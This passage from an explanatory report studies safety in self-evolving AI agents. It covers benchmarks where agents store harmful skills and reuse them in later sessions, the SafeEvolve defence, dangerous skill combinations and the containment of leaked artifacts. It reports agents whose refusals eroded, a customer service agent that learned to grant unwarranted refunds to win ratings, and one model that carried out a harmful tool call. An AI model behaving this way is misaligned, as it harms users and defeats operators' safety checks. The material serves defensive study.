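Faster turnover made the problem worse in these experiments. When the system replaced a quarter of the library each round, harm fell back to its single-round level. When it replaced three quarters, the share of tasks that added a harmful skill reached 60% and was still rising after five rounds. Turnover removes harmful skills accepted earlier, but here it also made room for the skills the agent had just written. Cutting the number of harmless skills in the library from 232 to 64 also raised that share, from 42% to 60%.

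### From a saved skill to harm in a later session

An accepted harmful artifact does no damage until something uses it. Mao and colleagues built a benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, to follow a skill from the task that produced it to the task that reuses it. They recorded separately whether the agent wrote an unsafe skill, whether a later task retrieved it, and whether the agent then did harm.

The benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21. In each episode, three blocks of malicious tasks alternate with three blocks of related harmless ones, with three tasks in each block. The agent updates its skills after every block. After the last block, it gets three harmless tasks in a new session, with its conversation and files wiped but its skill library kept. Four agents and six ways of learning skills gave 21 combinations, all using the same language model. One of the methods is built into Hermes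 and ran only there.

All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 then caused harm there. An agent with no saved skills caused almost no harm on the same tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

In two combinations studied more closely, most of the damage came early. Harm in the new session reached 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks and 41.3% after all nine. The size of the early jump is uncertain, because harm was already 16.0% before any malicious task, whereas the same two combinations averaged 4% in the test with only harmless tasks. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates barely helped. The unsafe step stayed in the skill while the agent improved the rest of it.

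These deliberately malicious tasks made up half of what the agents learned from, so an operator can't use the results to estimate how often an undirected search would store something harmful. The results also don't provide a value for R, because nobody counted how many unsafe skills descended from earlier ones. But they show that a harmful skill, once stored, often survives until a later task requires it.

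### SafeEvolve's checks at writing and at reuse

Mao and colleagues also built a defence, SafeEvolve, which acts at two points. The first is when the agent writes a skill. A language model, the critic, reads the skill together with its lineage record, which holds the skill's origin, revisions, earlier audits and results in use. The critic gives the skill a risk score between 0 and 1 and marks unsafe passages. A second model, the deleter, can cut those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it cannot add anything. The repaired skill replaces the original if it still loads and the critic gives it a lower risk score. The system attempts at most two repairs.

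If no repair works, SafeEvolve adds the original skill to the library with its audit attached, so a skill that the critic rates as dangerous can still get in.

The other checks happen when SafeEvolve retrieves skills for a task. It ranks them by estimated usefulness minus risk, so it tends to choose a safer skill over a suspect one. When a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve marks every skill retrieved for it, and it retires a skill after two marks or if the skill's risk reaches 0.6. The library holds at most 32 active skills, and SafeEvolve removes the ones with the lowest usefulness minus risk first.

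The table shows the results in the new session for OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods.

| Protection | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks that ended in harm | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same upkeep, no safety information | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw (fixed rules) | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
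| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut unsafe retrieval by three quarters and harm by four fifths. In the second row, a version that only dropped skills that weren't useful, on the same schedule and with the same size limit, achieved 13.3 points of the 17.3-point fall in harm. This suggests that much of the fall had little to do with judging safety. SecureClaw, which used a set of fixed rules, nearly matched SafeEvolve on harm and kept far more useful work. Each row covers 150 test tasks, with six harmful outcomes for SafeEvolve and seven for SecureClaw.

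SafeEvolve's clear advantage was in keeping unsafe skills out of use, mostly because it retired them. No later task retrieved any of the 169 skills that reached the limit of two harmful uses. With retirement switched off, tasks retrieved 144 of 150 such skills again. In an archive, retirement lowers n because a retired artifact has no more offspring. The weakness is that somebody or something has to notice the harm twice first. A leak that does its damage slowly, or on a user's computer, might never be recorded as harmful.

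SafeEvolve-UP also tests a repair on harmless tasks before accepting it, which recovered most of the lost usefulness. With or without these added tests, 19% of the skills written were still unsafe, about half the rate with no protection.

### Safety can decline without an attacker

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning unintentionally makes it less safe. They also tested agents that save lessons from past work. A coding agent spent three rounds collecting strategies from ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate on a separate set of harmful programming requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

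In another test, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, but its safe behavior had collapsed by round 60. In the logs, the agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as the way to please customers. Models that trained themselves declined more gradually.

The refund record was an accurate account of a harmless event, so no sensible gate would have rejected it. The harm came from what the agent inferred from it. Such a record has no harmful offspring, so R doesn't measure its harm either, but it can affect every later decision the agent makes. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate only to 66.9%. The other remedies that Shao and colleagues tried also restored only part of the lost safety.

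*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the October 2026 survey, similarly concludes from a pool of 683 papers that information that was legitimate when an agent stored it can become unsafe when the agent gives it more authority or applies it more widely. One of the checks it covers stores a label with each memory that records what its source had the authority to decide. In a test on 350 pairs of cases, such labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to none, and authorised tasks succeeded as often as before. A label would probably not have helped with the refund, since the agent was entitled to grant it.

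Another check accepts a new skill only if the evidence for it comes from several independent sources. It blocked all 25 harmful candidates that rested on a single source. But the check relied on the experimenters to specify which records belonged together, and a group of contributors could pretend to be independent. It is also unclear what would count as an independent source in an archive where everything descends from one ancestor.

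### Harm from combination

Sometimes each stored artifact is harmless on its own, and harm appears only when an agent uses two of them together. For example, one skill might only read private files and another only send data over the internet, but an agent with both can send private files to a stranger.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that, for skills defined by what they allow an agent to do, every part of a safe combination is safe, but safe parts can make an unsafe combination. A gate that checks artifacts one at a time can't prevent this, even if its classifier has a miss rate of zero, because each part is safe on its own.

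It is harder to say how common this is. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 skills from a public registry. Of these, 651 passed inspection on their own, which makes 211,575 pairs. A scanner flagged 22% of the pairs because their combined abilities matched a forbidden pattern, such as reading files and sending data out. A human reviewer, helped by two language models, then checked 200 of the matches. The results imply that about 18% of all the matches were real risks, or roughly 4% of pairs (about 8,600).

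*Scan Before You Install* (2026) reached a much lower count. Across 1,587 skills, it found two vulnerabilities that arise only when skills are combined. They involved four skills, none of which its single-skill analysis had flagged. Wang and colleagues counted pairs that give an agent a dangerous set of abilities, whereas the scan looked for specific paths, such as one by which an agent could send the contents of a private session to Slack. The number of pairs that would ever cause trouble is probably much closer to the lower count.

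A risky pair can make harm possible, but whether the harm occurs also depends on the language model. Wang and colleagues directly asked several models to misuse such a pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the harmful tool call in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with none installed.

An archive of a million artifacts contains about 500 billion pairs, and far more groups of three. Checking them all on entry is infeasible, but most pairs are never used together. If an agent retrieves five skills for a task, they form only ten pairs, so the operator can check the set just before the agent uses it. ChainGuard, one of the defences in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, does something similar at installation by examining a new skill together with those already installed.

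By contrast, when MAP-Elites combines parts of two harmless parents, it produces a single new artifact, and the safety classifier evaluates all of it.

### Dealing with a leak and its descendants

The experiments with planted skills show why it may not be enough to delete a harmful artifact when a reviewer finds it. By then, the artifact may have descendants that no longer depend on it.

A lineage record makes those descendants much easier to find. The leak in the example had 20 offspring, eight of them harmful. If the archive stores whatever the gate accepts, and the gate accepts 30% of harmful offspring, the archive holds about 2.4 of the harmful ones and nearly all of the 12 harmless ones. About one in six of the leak's stored offspring is then harmful, compared with one in 20,000 artifacts picked at random. Reviewing a known leak's relatives is by far the most efficient way to find more,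 provided the system recorded lineage from the start.

The record is less helpful when artifacts have several parents. Suppose a language model reads three stored examples before it writes a new one, as in ACES. In a full archive, each artifact then has three stored children on average, and after 12 generations a single leak could have as many as 531,000 descendants. Most would contain nothing that came from it. An operator who deleted every descendant could lose half of an archive of a million, so it makes more sense to use the record to choose which artifacts to review.

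Quarantine keeps an artifact out of use until someone has checked it. Wu and colleagues propose a library with two levels. Everything the agent writes goes into a quarantine it can't read from, and the agent can retrieve only skills that a curator has signed. They prove that harm can't spread from the agent's own skills, assuming that nobody can forge a signature and that no skill written by the agent leaves quarantine during the period the proof covers. Under the second assumption, an open-ended search could not build on anything it had discovered. Once a curator starts approving the agent's skills, the guarantee depends on how often the curator is wrong.

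A milder rule would let the search breed from an unreviewed artifact only a few times. In the first example, a cap of eight offspring lowers R from 2.4 to 0.96, and a cap of four lowers it to 0.48. At 0.48, each leaked artifact leads to about two harmful artifacts in total, including itself. The best harmless parents would also reach the cap, so reviewers would have to clear them quickly or the search would slow down, but they would be reading a few heavily used artifacts instead of the whole archive.

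Re-screening the archive with a newer gate, the last step of the retraining cycle, needs no lineage record and can find leaks that nobody suspects. If it removes a share x of leaks before they breed, R falls to R(1 − x), so a lineage with R = 2.4 starts to shrink once x passes about 58%. Running the same gate again would achieve nothing, and a new gate trained on similar examples may well miss the same leaks. In an archive of a million artifacts, a new gate that wrongly rejects 1% of harmless ones would reject about 10,000 of them. The operator could quarantine rejected artifacts until someone has reviewed them.

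Removing a harmful artifact from a MAP-Elites archive leaves its cell empty, and the same gate may soon accept a similar artifact for it. The operator should correct the gate before emptying the cell, or keep the cell closed until the gate is corrected. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends quarantining a harmful item and recording its lineage before deleting it, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find other harmful items. It also recommends retesting the agent after it resumes learning, to see whether the harm comes back.

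The survey found little evidence so far on how well any system repairs a harmful artifact's descendants. It describes SafeEvolve as retiring individual skills, but not as cleaning up what those skills had produced. A clean-up also reaches only the copies the operator can find. Deleting a leaked skill from the archive doesn't remove it from the machines of users who have already installed it.
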